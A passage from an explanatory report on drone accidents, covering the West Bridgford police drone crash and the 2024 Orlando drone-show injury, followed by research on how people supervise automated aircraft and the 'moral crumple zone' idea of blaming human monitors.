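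### Nine seconds over West Bridgford

A police drone crashed in West Bridgford at about 4.23am on 1 June 2026 while officers were using it to search for suspects. It was a DJI Matrice 300, a four-rotor model weighing more than seven kilograms. According to UKNIP (2026), a news outlet that reported the AAIB's findings, the drone had been flying for just over four minutes when the controller displayed a warning to land and check the sleeves that hold the motor arms in place. The drone was about 380 feet up and 355 metres from the pilot.

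The pilot began to bring the drone back. Nine seconds later, the controller displayed a propulsion fault and an instruction to make a forced landing. One of the drone's arms had folded. It spun out of control and fell onto a residential street, scattering wreckage over about 20 metres of road and throwing its batteries onto a footpath. Nobody was injured.

No command available to the pilot could have worked in the nine seconds after the warning. Returning was a reasonable response, but the drone would have had to cover the 355 metres at about 142 kilometres an hour, with no time left for the descent. Landing directly below would have required an average descent of almost 13 metres per second from the instant of the warning, leaving the pilot no time to read the message or check what was underneath. A multirotor that descends too fast can also lose lift in its own downwash.

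A kill switch would not have helped either, since stopping the remaining motors would only have started the fall. A parachute might have slowed the drone, but UKNIP does not mention one. Without air resistance, a seven-kilogram object falling from 380 feet hits the ground with about 8,000 joules. Even if air resistance removed nine-tenths of that energy, the remainder would be about ten times the 80-joule limit.

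Some pilots get less than nine seconds' warning. A Norfolk police pilot had "one second's warning" before a Matrice 210 fell during a search for a missing person, according to Police Professional's *Crash warning issued over police drones*. The AAIB lists a Matrice 300 that fell without warning in Brandon, County Durham, in August 2025 and landed in a controlled area.

### The check that would have prevented the crash

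The Matrice 300's motor arms fold so that the drone fits in its case. Before flight, someone extends each arm, slides a collar over the hinge and twists the collar to lock it, as the AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) explains. At West Bridgford, three collars were still secure in the wreckage, but the rear right one had come off its thread. DJI concluded that the arm had not been installed correctly. DJI has an interest in blaming assembly rather than design, but its explanation is consistent with only one collar having come loose, and with several earlier crashes.

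In August 2021, a Matrice 300 was searching for a missing person over Old Trafford, Manchester, when one of its arms folded back at a height of 63 metres. The drone automatically began an emergency landing on three rotors, with no delay for human reaction, but still hit the ground in a rapidly descending arc, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident DJI Matrice 300 RTK unreg., Tuesday 3 August 2021*. DJI thought it highly likely that someone had not fully tightened the arm's collar.

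Two weeks later, another Matrice 300 fell in Gloucestershire. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice 300* (2022) identifies a loose collar as a possible cause, based on damage to one arm. In Chester that November, an arm folded soon after launch because it had not been fully secured. CHIRP (2022) then described the Old Trafford crash in its newsletter for drone pilots, so the danger was public knowledge four years before the West Bridgford flight.

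Yet the police force's pre-flight checklist did not require anyone to confirm that the arms were locked. The pilot had put them in position at the start of his shift, but he did not specifically check the locks again before the accident flight. UKNIP reports that the AAIB also found shortcomings in how the force recorded and verified its checks.

The decisive safeguard was the check before take-off, when the pilot could have found and tightened a loose collar without time pressure. Four minutes into the flight, the same fault left him nine seconds to react and no command that would have helped. The force now requires pilots to check before every flight that the collars are aligned, tight and undamaged, and a second person also checks them when one is available. The National Police Chiefs' Council sent safety guidance to other forces that fly the model.

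A checklist relies on people to follow it, and the Nogales pilot had one within reach. A mechanism that prevented take-off with an unlocked arm would depend less on memory. The Matrice could evidently detect some sign of trouble with its arms, since it displayed the warning, but by then it was 380 feet above a street.

### What a ground operator can fairly answer for

The AAIB (2021) states that nobody should use its reports to assign blame or determine liability. Its findings can still help to show what each person did and did not control.

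At Goodwood, the remote pilot recognised the loss of control and called for the kill switch at once. It would be unfair to blame him for the switch's failure, but he was responsible for other decisions. He flew at more than twice the permitted speed and took off 85 metres from the agreed point. He also skipped a low hover to check the controls, which the AAIB said might have revealed a problem in time to abort the flight.

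Speeding did not break the radio link, so it is a poor reason to blame him for the fly-away. But it did expose the guests to more danger, and he could fairly be held responsible for that even if the flight had ended safely. In mitigation, he was 22, with 20 hours of flying experience, and the drone had no speed display. He had practised the routine in Australia, but nobody had measured his speed.

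He was also Alauda's chief remote pilot, responsible for its flight procedures and for compliance with the CAA's conditions, so some of his responsibility comes from his management role rather than his actions at the controls. Alauda bears more of the responsibility because it built the switch, failed to test it properly and made false claims in its safety case. The AAIB found that the company's neglect of compliance, quality control and safety contributed to the accident.

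Alauda's first account of the crash could have shifted the blame onto the crew. In an occurrence report that the CAA received 48 days after the crash, the company claimed that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the drone was above the crowd. The remote pilot later confirmed that this was not what had happened, and Alauda could not establish where the claim had come from. If investigators had accepted it, they would have judged a decision nobody made and overlooked the failure of the kill switch. The drone carried no flight recorder that could have shown which account was correct.

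The West Bridgford pilot did what the first warning required, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that a better pilot could have saved the drone. Responsibility for the collar is harder to assign. The pilot had set up the arms himself, and a trained pilot can reasonably be expected to lock them. But it is easy to miss a part that looks ready, which is why checklists exist. The police force wrote the checklist and was better placed than any single pilot to learn from the crashes of 2021. The pilot may bear some responsibility for the loose arm, but the force bears more for letting the flight depend on his remembering to lock it. Liability for a defective product is a separate question (see the section on who pays).

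An inquiry can still begin by examining an individual's conduct. DroneXL (2025) reports that after a Kent Police drone injured a child in 2025, the Independent Office for Police Conduct served a misconduct notice on a special inspector involved in the flight. Such a notice places an officer's conduct under formal scrutiny but does not automatically lead to disciplinary action.

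## One pilot and a drone show: Orlando 2024

The pilots at Goodwood and West Bridgford each had a single drone to bring down, but the pilot of a light show has hundreds in the air at once, and a command that saves one can make others collide. On 21 December 2024, drones crashed into each other at the start of a holiday show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show.

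### The settings behind the collisions

Sky Elements, a Texas company, was the operating organisation, and the City of Orlando called it its vendor. Thousands of people were watching, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes 500 drones laid out in a grid on a small peninsula in the lake. Each had four propellers, measured less than 11 inches across and weighed 2.18 pounds, just under a kilogram. The report mentions one remote pilot in command and gives no figure for the rest of the crew. US rules normally limit a remote pilot to one drone at a time, so the company flew under a waiver from the FAA. (The next section deals with how many aircraft one person can supervise.)

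For such a show, the crew tells the software where the centre is and which way the show faces, and every drone receives its own flight path. After the countdown, the drones fly these paths by themselves. The pilot watches the drones and their data and can override them.

Both settings were wrong that night. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local station's summary of the final report, the centre was about 5 metres out of place. As a result, the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, and several crossed during the climb. If the drones stood a metre apart, for example, a 5-metre error could give a drone the path meant for one five places away.

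The heading was off by about 7 degrees, which moved the show about 18 metres (59 feet) closer to the spectators. A small angle can do this because the shift grows with distance from the point about which the show turns:

*shift ≈ distance × 0.122*

A 7-degree error moves a drone by only 1.2 metres when it is 10 metres from that point, but by 18 metres when it is 147 metres away. A heading error that is barely noticeable beside the launch grid can therefore put a drone far out of position at the edge of the audience.

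The geofence was also out of date. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had cut the buffer between the flight area and the fence from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not changed the setting on his laptop. This left the fence 4 metres too far out, so a stray drone could get closer to the crowd before crossing it.

The crew was also short of time. About five drones did not accept their launch data, and the last of the 500 joined the network only five minutes before the start. The crew then rebooted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. At take-off, the drones did not rise in even layers. According to the preliminary report, nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths, and FOX 35 Orlando ran the headline *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*. The final report names the misplaced centre as the probable cause.

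WDBO also reports that an adjustment to the centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. This did no harm if the other two were the ones the crew removed, but WDBO does not say whether they were.

### Why so many drones failed together

Drones in a fleet can fail one by one, through a worn motor or a weak battery, or together because they share the same data. Suppose each of 500 drones has a one in 1,000 chance (an invented rate) of failing during a show, independently of the others. At least one will fail in about four shows out of ten, so the pilot will get used to seeing it. Five or more will fail in only about one show in 6,000. If five drones misbehave at the same time, separate failures are an unlikely explanation, and the pilot should suspect something that could affect all of them.

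The 7-degree error at Lake Eola also weakened the safeguard, because it turned the geofence along with the show and put both too close to the audience. No alarm that compared a drone's position with the programmed boundary would have revealed the mistake, because the boundary itself was in the wrong place. The Goodwood kill switch had a similar weakness, because it was in the same box as the flight controls it was meant to back up.

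An accident in Durham, England, in March 2025 involved the same model of drone, but only one drone was faulty. The AAIB reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, gave the drone false position and height estimates. It climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres, and its motors cut automatically. The other 539 drones in the show did not have the fault, so there was no reason to stop them all. Still, the faulty drone landed 50 metres beyond the 60-metre-deep safety area.

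### The drone that hit the boy

Each drone at Lake Eola recorded its flight on a memory card, so investigators had the kind of evidence they lacked at Goodwood. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the final report's account of the drone that struck the child. The drone was in the air for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and descended after an impact, presumably with another drone. It reached as much as 66 miles per hour before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed, when it hit the boy, was about 45 miles per hour.

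These figures suggest that the drone's motors were still driving it before it left the permitted area. Without air resistance, an object dropped from 138 feet would hit the ground at about 64 miles per hour, and the drone was already going faster than that inside the area. The preliminary report describes one drone "streaking towards the audience" in a video of the show. The later loss of speed would fit a motor cut at the fence followed by air resistance, although FOX 35 Orlando does not report a motor cut.

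At 45 miles per hour, a drone of this weight has about 200 joules of kinetic energy. That is two and a half times the European 80-joule limit, which did not apply in Florida.

Updating the geofence alone would have gained very little time. At 66 miles per hour, a drone crosses the extra 4 metres of geofence buffer in about a seventh of a second, and the 18 metres by which the show was out of position in about six-tenths of a second.

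FOX 35 Orlando reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. That equals the number recovered, about 42 by the company and one by the police. Investigators believe another five fell into the lake, which would bring the total to 48, or nearly one in ten of those that took off.

### The choice between stopping and continuing

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on the control station. He told investigators that he had considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the airborne drones and their planned flight paths, and had concluded that continuing was safest for the audience. He said that intervening could have created further hazards.

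The preliminary report does not list the commands available to him. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026), which now governs Sky Elements' shows, lists the usual ones. The dangers in the table are inferences from how a fleet flies.

| Command | What each drone does | Danger with hundreds in the air |
|---|---|---|
| Show hold | Hovers where it is | Damaged drones keep falling, perhaps onto others below. The pilot still has to land the fleet before the batteries run down. |
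| Return to home | Flies back to its own starting point | Hundreds of drones leave their planned paths at once, and their routes home may cross. |
| Land now | Descends from where it is | Drones can come down on top of each other, in the lake or on anyone underneath. |
| Kill | Stops its motors | Every working drone becomes a falling object, and one that is moving sideways keeps going. |
| No command | Continues the show | Working drones keep their planned spacing if their paths are right, but the fault may strike again. |

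Ending the flight is usually the cautious choice with a single drone, but a fleet-wide command makes hundreds of working drones change what they are doing while broken ones fall through them. The pilot could have avoided this by shutting down only the damaged drones, but he would have had to identify them at night among nearly 500. Automatic onboard responses are better suited to this because each drone can react to its own fault without changing how the others fly.

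The pilot's reasoning was therefore sound but incomplete, and the remaining drones landed without further trouble. But the good outcome is weak evidence that he chose well. His decision to continue would look reckless if a second group of drones had collided a minute later. The published findings don't suggest that he knew why the drones had collided, and without knowing that, he could not be sure the collisions were over. The whole show was also still 18 metres too close to the crowd, and the geofence had the same error.

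The steps he mentioned for pausing are a separate problem, because a pilot is more likely to do nothing if an emergency command is slow to carry out. Sky Elements was much better placed than he was to work out, before any show, which command would be safest after a mass collision and to rehearse it.

The FAA's 2026 waiver now sets rules for much of this decision. The pilot must hold the show and land the drones if five or more behave abnormally, and must land them immediately if three hit the outer geofence, one catches fire, or two collide without triggering a normal automatic response. Drones that land themselves as designed, for example because of a low battery, don't count towards the five. These rules would have required the Lake Eola pilot to stop, but the waiver only took effect in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Sky Elements had similar limits in 2024.

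Fixed limits may sometimes require the pilot to land at once when carrying on would be less dangerous, but they spare the pilot from comparing five bad options in a few seconds.

### Whether stopping would have prevented the injury

The pilot's decision to continue after the collisions probably made no difference to the boy. The drone that hit him had been flying for less than a minute, and its dive began with one of those collisions. It had probably already struck him by the time the pilot had seen what was happening and considered a pause.

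A command could have helped only if it came almost immediately. A drone dropped from 138 feet lands in about three seconds, and one under power could land sooner or later depending on its direction. Commands to hold, return or land work only if the drone can still control its flight, and this one apparently could not. Stopping its motors in the first second might have dropped it nearly straight down. A second or two later, it could plausibly have been moving fast enough to continue towards the crowd even with its motors off, given the Durham drone's long fall.

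The pilot had an earlier chance to stop the fleet, when the layers rose unevenly. At an assumed climb rate of 4 metres per second, a drone takes about ten seconds to reach 138 feet, so he may have had at least that long. If he had stopped the fleet while it was low, fewer drones would have crossed paths, and those that fell would have gained less speed. This might well have prevented the injury. The uneven layers might also count as abnormal behaviour by five or more drones, in which case the 2026 rule would have required him to stop the fleet then.

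It is harder to say that he should have acted on what he saw in 2024. A ragged take-off is an ambiguous sign, and it is unclear how obvious it was from where he stood. Within about ten seconds, he would have had to notice it, decide that it was more than untidiness, and be willing to ruin a city's holiday show over a suspicion.

Delaying the start was by far the safest intervention, because the drones were still on the ground and checking the centre, heading and geofence would have put nobody at risk. The pilot told investigators that "another 5–10 minutes of pushback", by which he evidently meant a later start, and one more run through the checklist might have made the difference.

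### Who answered for the accident

The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. He was experienced, having flown about 300 shows in three years, and setting up the show was part of his job. He was under time pressure but did not face an emergency, so he can fairly be blamed in part for starting before he had checked everything.

But the investigators also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings, so a wrong number entered by one person could reach hundreds of drones unchecked. The company had also changed its geofence standard less than two weeks before a busy show and relied on each pilot to update a laptop. In its response, Sky Elements agreed with the findings and said its procedures "were not followed that night". That fairly describes the unchanged geofence, but following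 the existing procedures would not have provided a second check.

The FAA suspended a remote pilot's licence for "multiple safety violations" at Lake Eola. The pilot was one of eight remote pilots against whom it took licence action in 2025. Its announcement does not give the length of the suspension or specify the violations.

Sky Elements had the FAA's permission to fly by the summer of 2025. WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones* reports that the FAA authorised the company to fly in Orlando again, over a theme park, and the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) covers flights by the company from 4 July. A 2026 FAA waiver permits up to 1,000 drones at once, twice as many as at Lake Eola, and another (FAA, 2026) lets the company fly a show over people at a particular event.

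The FAA's waivers also make a named person at the company answerable for safety. The *Certificate of Waiver* for a series of flights in New Orleans, signed 18 days before the Orlando accident, calls this person "directly responsible" and requires him to ensure that the pilot complies with its terms. The 2026 waiver repeats the clause. A pilot's mistake therefore does not relieve the company of its own regulatory duty.

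The boy's mother sued Sky Elements and the City of Orlando, alleging that her son had suffered severe and permanent injuries. The parties have reached a proposed settlement, which still needed a judge's approval in mid-September 2026. Courts often review settlements for injured children because children cannot agree to one themselves. The terms are confidential, so the public may never learn how much the family will receive or how the company and the city will share the cost. The settlement will also leave open whether a court would have found either of them liable (the section on who pays covers the general rules).

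### A second pilot and locked settings

Soon after the accident, Sky Elements proposed more preparation time on site, more pilot training, and an on-call chief pilot or second-in-command who would confirm that the crew had completed every step. By September 2026, according to FOX 35 Orlando, the company required two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings and larger safety zones, and it locked the flight settings. Dallas Innovates' *FAA waiver* reports that it also backs the Drone Light Show Alliance, an industry group that released safety standards in January 2026.

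The FAA's 2026 waiver requires a second pilot. Both pilots must agree on the final show plan and sign the checklist. If anyone changes a setting after that which could affect the flight or the geofence, the crew must reassess the show and complete a new checklist, and the company's responsible person must agree to the change. The waiver also requires one visual observer for every 500 drones and an alert to the pilot whenever a drone leaves its geofence.

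Locked settings should help most with the geofence, because a pilot no longer has to remember a recent change. The second pilot's value depends on how he or she checks the other settings, because two people who look at the same wrong number on the same laptop can both approve it. To catch a misplaced centre, the second pilot would need to compare the number with something outside the software, such as a separate measurement of the launch grid's position.

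## What experiments show about people who monitor automated aircraft

Once the show began at Orlando, the pilot had almost nothing to do until the drones collided, and then he had seconds to make a very hard decision. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to create this kind of job. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person, who must then handle rare and difficult cases with little practice.

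Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. An operator who watches instead of controlling loses manual skill, so a former expert who takes over may overcorrect like a beginner. Knowledge of how the system behaves becomes harder to recall when it is rarely needed. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Workers who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but nobody gets that time in an emergency. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

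Watching for rare events is also hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. The Goodwood crew had a similar problem because they could not tell in flight whether their kill switch still worked. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

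In her paper, she argued from existing research and did not run a new experiment. She also noted a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. Ground operators who have only ever supervised an autopilot belong to those later generations.

### Taking over after the automation fails

Researchers call the difficulty of taking over from automation the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a decision. When the expert system failed, participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Participants' loss of situation awareness depended largely on how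 much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris linked the loss to a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving answers.

Their finding concerns the "understand" and "choose" steps of an intervention. A ground operator can be looking at the screen when a fault appears and still respond slowly, because they have not been following why the drone is doing what it does.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes a later test in which 30 people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. On most drones, the autopilot already does this.

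Research on automated cars gives a rough idea of how long a takeover can last. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control of a highly automated car, and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. The West Bridgford pilot had nine seconds. A ground operator who is already watching the drone should be faster than a driver who has stopped watching the road, and a drone that stabilises itself does not need steadying by hand. Still, judging by the car figures, the one-second reaction time in EASA's margin calculation looks like a best case when the failure is unexpected.

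### Four hours with little to do

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. Each participant monitored four drones and chose areas for them to search, according to MIT News. The simulation needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

Participants were distracted almost half of the time, and they became less able to stay focused on the task as the session went on. The researchers also write that reaction times "generally decreased". Taken literally, this means that people responded faster while watching less, but it could also mean that their reactions got worse.

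People who were often distracted could still perform well. The best performer spent most of the session watching the screen, sometimes while doing something else. But the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the time, because he switched back to the task often enough to help the automation when necessary. Most of the top five were distracted for even longer than he was.

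Regular glances are enough when a problem can wait. A drone that has found a possible target can circle for a few minutes until somebody looks, but one whose motor arm folds in flight cannot wait that long. If a ground operator looks away for a third of the mission, about a third of sudden failures will begin while nobody is watching. An audible alarm can call back the operator, who still has to work out what has happened. High scores in this experiment are therefore weak evidence that a distracted person can handle an emergency.

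### Trusting the software too much or too little

A ground operator who watches closely can still make mistakes by accepting whatever the software proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human or an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

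People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and participants' overconfidence also affected the results.

The participants were members of the public, and no real aircraft depended on their answers. Identifying an aircraft is also closer to a military targeting decision than to diagnosing a motor fault. Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI rather than teaching them, so the pattern does not prove that more instruction would remove the bias. It does suggest that a short introduction to a system could leave operators overconfident in it.

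Too little trust in automation is also dangerous. The Watchkeeper pilot at Aberporth cut the engine during an automatic climb that would probably have succeeded, although his reasons are unknown. An operating organisation that only tells its pilots to be more sceptical of automation could cause more accidents like this.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Adding drones is one way to keep a ground operator busy, but eventually there will be too much to do. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working:

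*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a drone can work without help. Interaction time is how long the ground operator takes to deal with it, including the time needed to understand its situation. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can deal with four other drones while the first flies alone. The operator can therefore handle five drones in total, a number called the fan-out (60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5).

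With five drones, the operator has no spare time at all, and the arrangement works only if the drones ask for help in a perfect rotation. Real problems bunch together. The table shows what happens if 60 and 15 seconds are only averages and both times vary at random. (It uses exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory.)

| Drones | Share of time the ground operator is idle | Average wait before the operator turns to a drone |
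|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 s |
| 3 | 45% | 7 s |
| 5 | 20% | 19 s |
| 7 | 6% | 37 s |

When one operator monitors five drones, the supposed limit, a drone that needs attention waits 19 seconds on average before the operator starts to deal with it. That is about twice as long as the West Bridgford pilot had between the first warning and the loss of control. With three drones, the wait falls to 7 seconds, but the operator is idle for almost half the mission. This idle time allows a quick response, but it is also when people get bored and look away.

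Larger fleets are practical only if each drone rarely needs help. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, and each has an independent 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. The chance that none needs help is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 16.5%. In the remaining 1.7% of minutes, or about one minute per hour, two or more need help at once.

Overlaps are more likely if problems take longer than a minute to fix. If the first drone needs three minutes of attention, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the other 19 will need help before the operator finishes.

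These figures all assume that each drone's problems arise independently. If a gust of wind strikes in one minute out of 100 and gives every drone a 50% chance of needing help, two or more drones need help in 2.7% of minutes instead of 1.7%. The chance that five or more need help at once rises far more, from about one minute in 730,000 to about one in 100. A wrong setting shared by the whole fleet can have the same effect, as it did when the Orlando pilot lost control of 43 drones, too many for any ground operator to deal with one at a time.

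#### Six pilots and up to 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed in Singapore. Each pilot wore a mixed-reality headset and supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The headset showed a three-dimensional miniature of the buildings and drones, a flat map and a status board. The pilots launched recharged drones, changed routes and took manual control of drones that lost satellite positioning. They could fly only one drone manually at a time, while the others continued automatically.

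The researchers estimated from earlier trial runs and the task design that each drone would need about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds. Dividing the full interval by the attention time gives a fan-out of 10.6. This version of the formula has no "+ 1" because the 263 seconds already include the interaction time.

During each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation three times, hid the display and asked the pilot what was happening. The awareness scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the pilots rated their own workload on a ten-point scale.

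| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

A fleet of ten drones was within the calculated limit, and each drone did almost as much work as in a fleet of five. But the pilots were much less aware of which drones had stopped and why. Fan-out is therefore a better measure of how much work a fleet can do than of whether its supervisor is ready for an emergency.

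With 15 drones, the pilots mostly stopped trying to improve the routes and instead reacted to alerts. One said that five would be comfortable in the real world and ten would be "pushing it", while 15 was something "I only do in a simulator".

With only six people, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 is too small to mean anything. Larger fleets also had more positioning failures, so the pilots had to follow more faults as well as more drones. Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones partly because there was too little work, since the fleet covered about 480 of the 532 available points. Xu and colleagues did not compare their display with an ordinary one, so the experiment does not show whether the miniature helped. They treat 10.6 as an upper bound because radio delays and poor pictures would make real interactions slower.

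### Remedies and how well they worked

Bainbridge wanted alarms for any rare event that an operator must notice quickly, but warned that a mass of flashing lights would confuse people. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tried a chime that reminded people to look at the screen, whether or not anything was wrong. They modelled the chime on an earlier participant who was distracted about 45% of the time but performed nearly as well as the best by switching back and forth between distractions and the task.

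Nine students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) each completed two four-hour sessions, one with the chimes and one without. They each supervised four simulated vehicles and could read, eat or use a laptop. The required tasks would have taken 2.1% of each session, or about five minutes.

The chimes made no significant difference to attention or performance, and average scores were slightly worse with them. Some students found the reminders confusing because they were already watching. The most distracted student did better than average with the chimes and worse than average without them. The researchers took this as a sign that reminders might help people like him, but the evidence is weak because his score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first.

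The experiment was also a poor test of a cure for boredom, because few of its participants seemed bored. They were distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in a similar earlier study, and did about seven times as much work as the task required. A $250 prize for the best score may have motivated them. The gap between the two studies is a reason not to treat any single figure for distraction as typical of ground operators.

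An obvious response to the out-of-the-loop problem is to automate less. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, few studies had systematically tested researchers' assumption that a medium degree of automation would keep most of the benefits while preserving people's skills and awareness, and the results were mixed.

A driving experiment offers some support for keeping people physically involved. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one version, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

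Drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster when they shared the steering, and they kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. The researchers detected the driver's response slightly differently in each version, which could explain some of the gap in reaction times. They regard the results as preliminary.

Drivers also tended to report more control on the trips where they had reacted more slowly. The researchers had expected the opposite and are unsure why this happened. An operating organisation should therefore not rely on pilots' own sense of control to judge whether they could intervene in time.

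Shared steering would be hard to copy in many drones because a driver feels the automation's movements through the wheel at once, while a ground operator on a satellite link might feel them a second late. Having ground operators make some routine decisions, such as choosing the next search area, would be a more realistic way to keep them involved. George and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would add to the workload in a large fleet.

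Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them regular simulator practice if that was impossible. A simple simulator can teach how a system generally behaves, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general problem-solving rather than fixed responses.

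Her argument is convincing, particularly since the Nogales pilot had no Predator B simulator and had not completed his training in handing over control. But the experiments above did not test it, because none compared operators who had regular practice with operators who did not. An operating organisation therefore cannot use them to determine how much practice is enough.

Sky Elements now uses two pilots at every drone show. The experiments provide no direct evidence on how much this helps. The MIT students sat in groups of three, but each ran a separate mission. A second person could catch a fault while the first is busy, if the two have clearly divided the work. If both are supposed to watch everything, each may assume the other is doing it.

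Bainbridge argued that faults that develop within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, rather than better supervision. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, in her view nobody should build the system. A parachute that opens on a signal from an onboard sensor fits this advice much better than one that waits for a command.

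### From the laboratory to trained crews

*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes a dispute among researchers about how much laboratory conditions cause the vigilance problem. Peter Hancock attributes the decline in attention to the design of typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of being in charge. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that even a well-designed display does not remove the problem, because automation turns active controllers into monitors. Warm's group also found a decline in vigilance in a study using a drone task.

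Real drone missions can be monotonous. Mkrtchyan and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described 90% of the job as "sheer boredom", including 12 hours spent watching one house. Training does not make this kind of work less monotonous. Crews also work longer than the four-hour sessions in these experiments.

Trained crews have advantages over students and members of the public. They know the aircraft, have emergency procedures to follow and may have colleagues nearby. They also know that a mistake could injure somebody, which should make them more careful than participants in a simulation. The experienced pilots in the FleetScape experiment still lost track of drones as the fleet grew, but the session lasted seven minutes and the display was unfamiliar, so regular use might have improved their scores.

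Participants in experiments have an advantage over working crews because they expect something to happen. George and colleagues warned their drivers that the automation might fail, then made it fail on every automated trip, each less than two minutes long. A ground operator may fly for months without a serious fault. Hobbs told Marchbank that people in this position risk a "startle effect" when a monotonous flight suddenly becomes an emergency. He suggested that the comfortable chairs and dim lighting of some control stations may add to the problem by making operators sleepy.

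Laboratory experiments are more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long operators take to react to a rare emergency, even if trained crews choose better responses once they understand the problem. A tougher test would give an experienced crew an unannounced fault in a simulator near the end of a shift as long and dull as their real ones.

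## Blaming the human monitor: the Tempe prosecution and the "moral crumple zone"

People who monitor automation often react too late to a rare fault, and when somebody dies as a result, the monitor is an obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human in this way protects the technology at that person's expense.

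Elish had already made the argument for a general audience in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016), where she wrote that the idea goes beyond scapegoating. A moral crumple zone is built into the job, rather than chosen after an accident as a scapegoat can be. The software does most of the work, but the human remains formally responsible throughout and has to take over when something goes wrong.

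### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let coolant drain out. The backup water supply was blocked because somebody had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room displayed their position.

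The operators also had no gauge that directly measured the cooling water level. They inferred it from a tank that happened to stay full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

Other people had shaped that decision. Designers had left out the gauge, managers had tolerated weeks of trouble from the clogged pipe, and regulators had paid little attention to valve maintenance. But within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission later recommended more attention to control-room design, yet it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

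Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. Pilots have to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but one of them raised it. The stall became so extreme that the computer rejected the sensor readings and silenced the warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which made the right action seem wrong.

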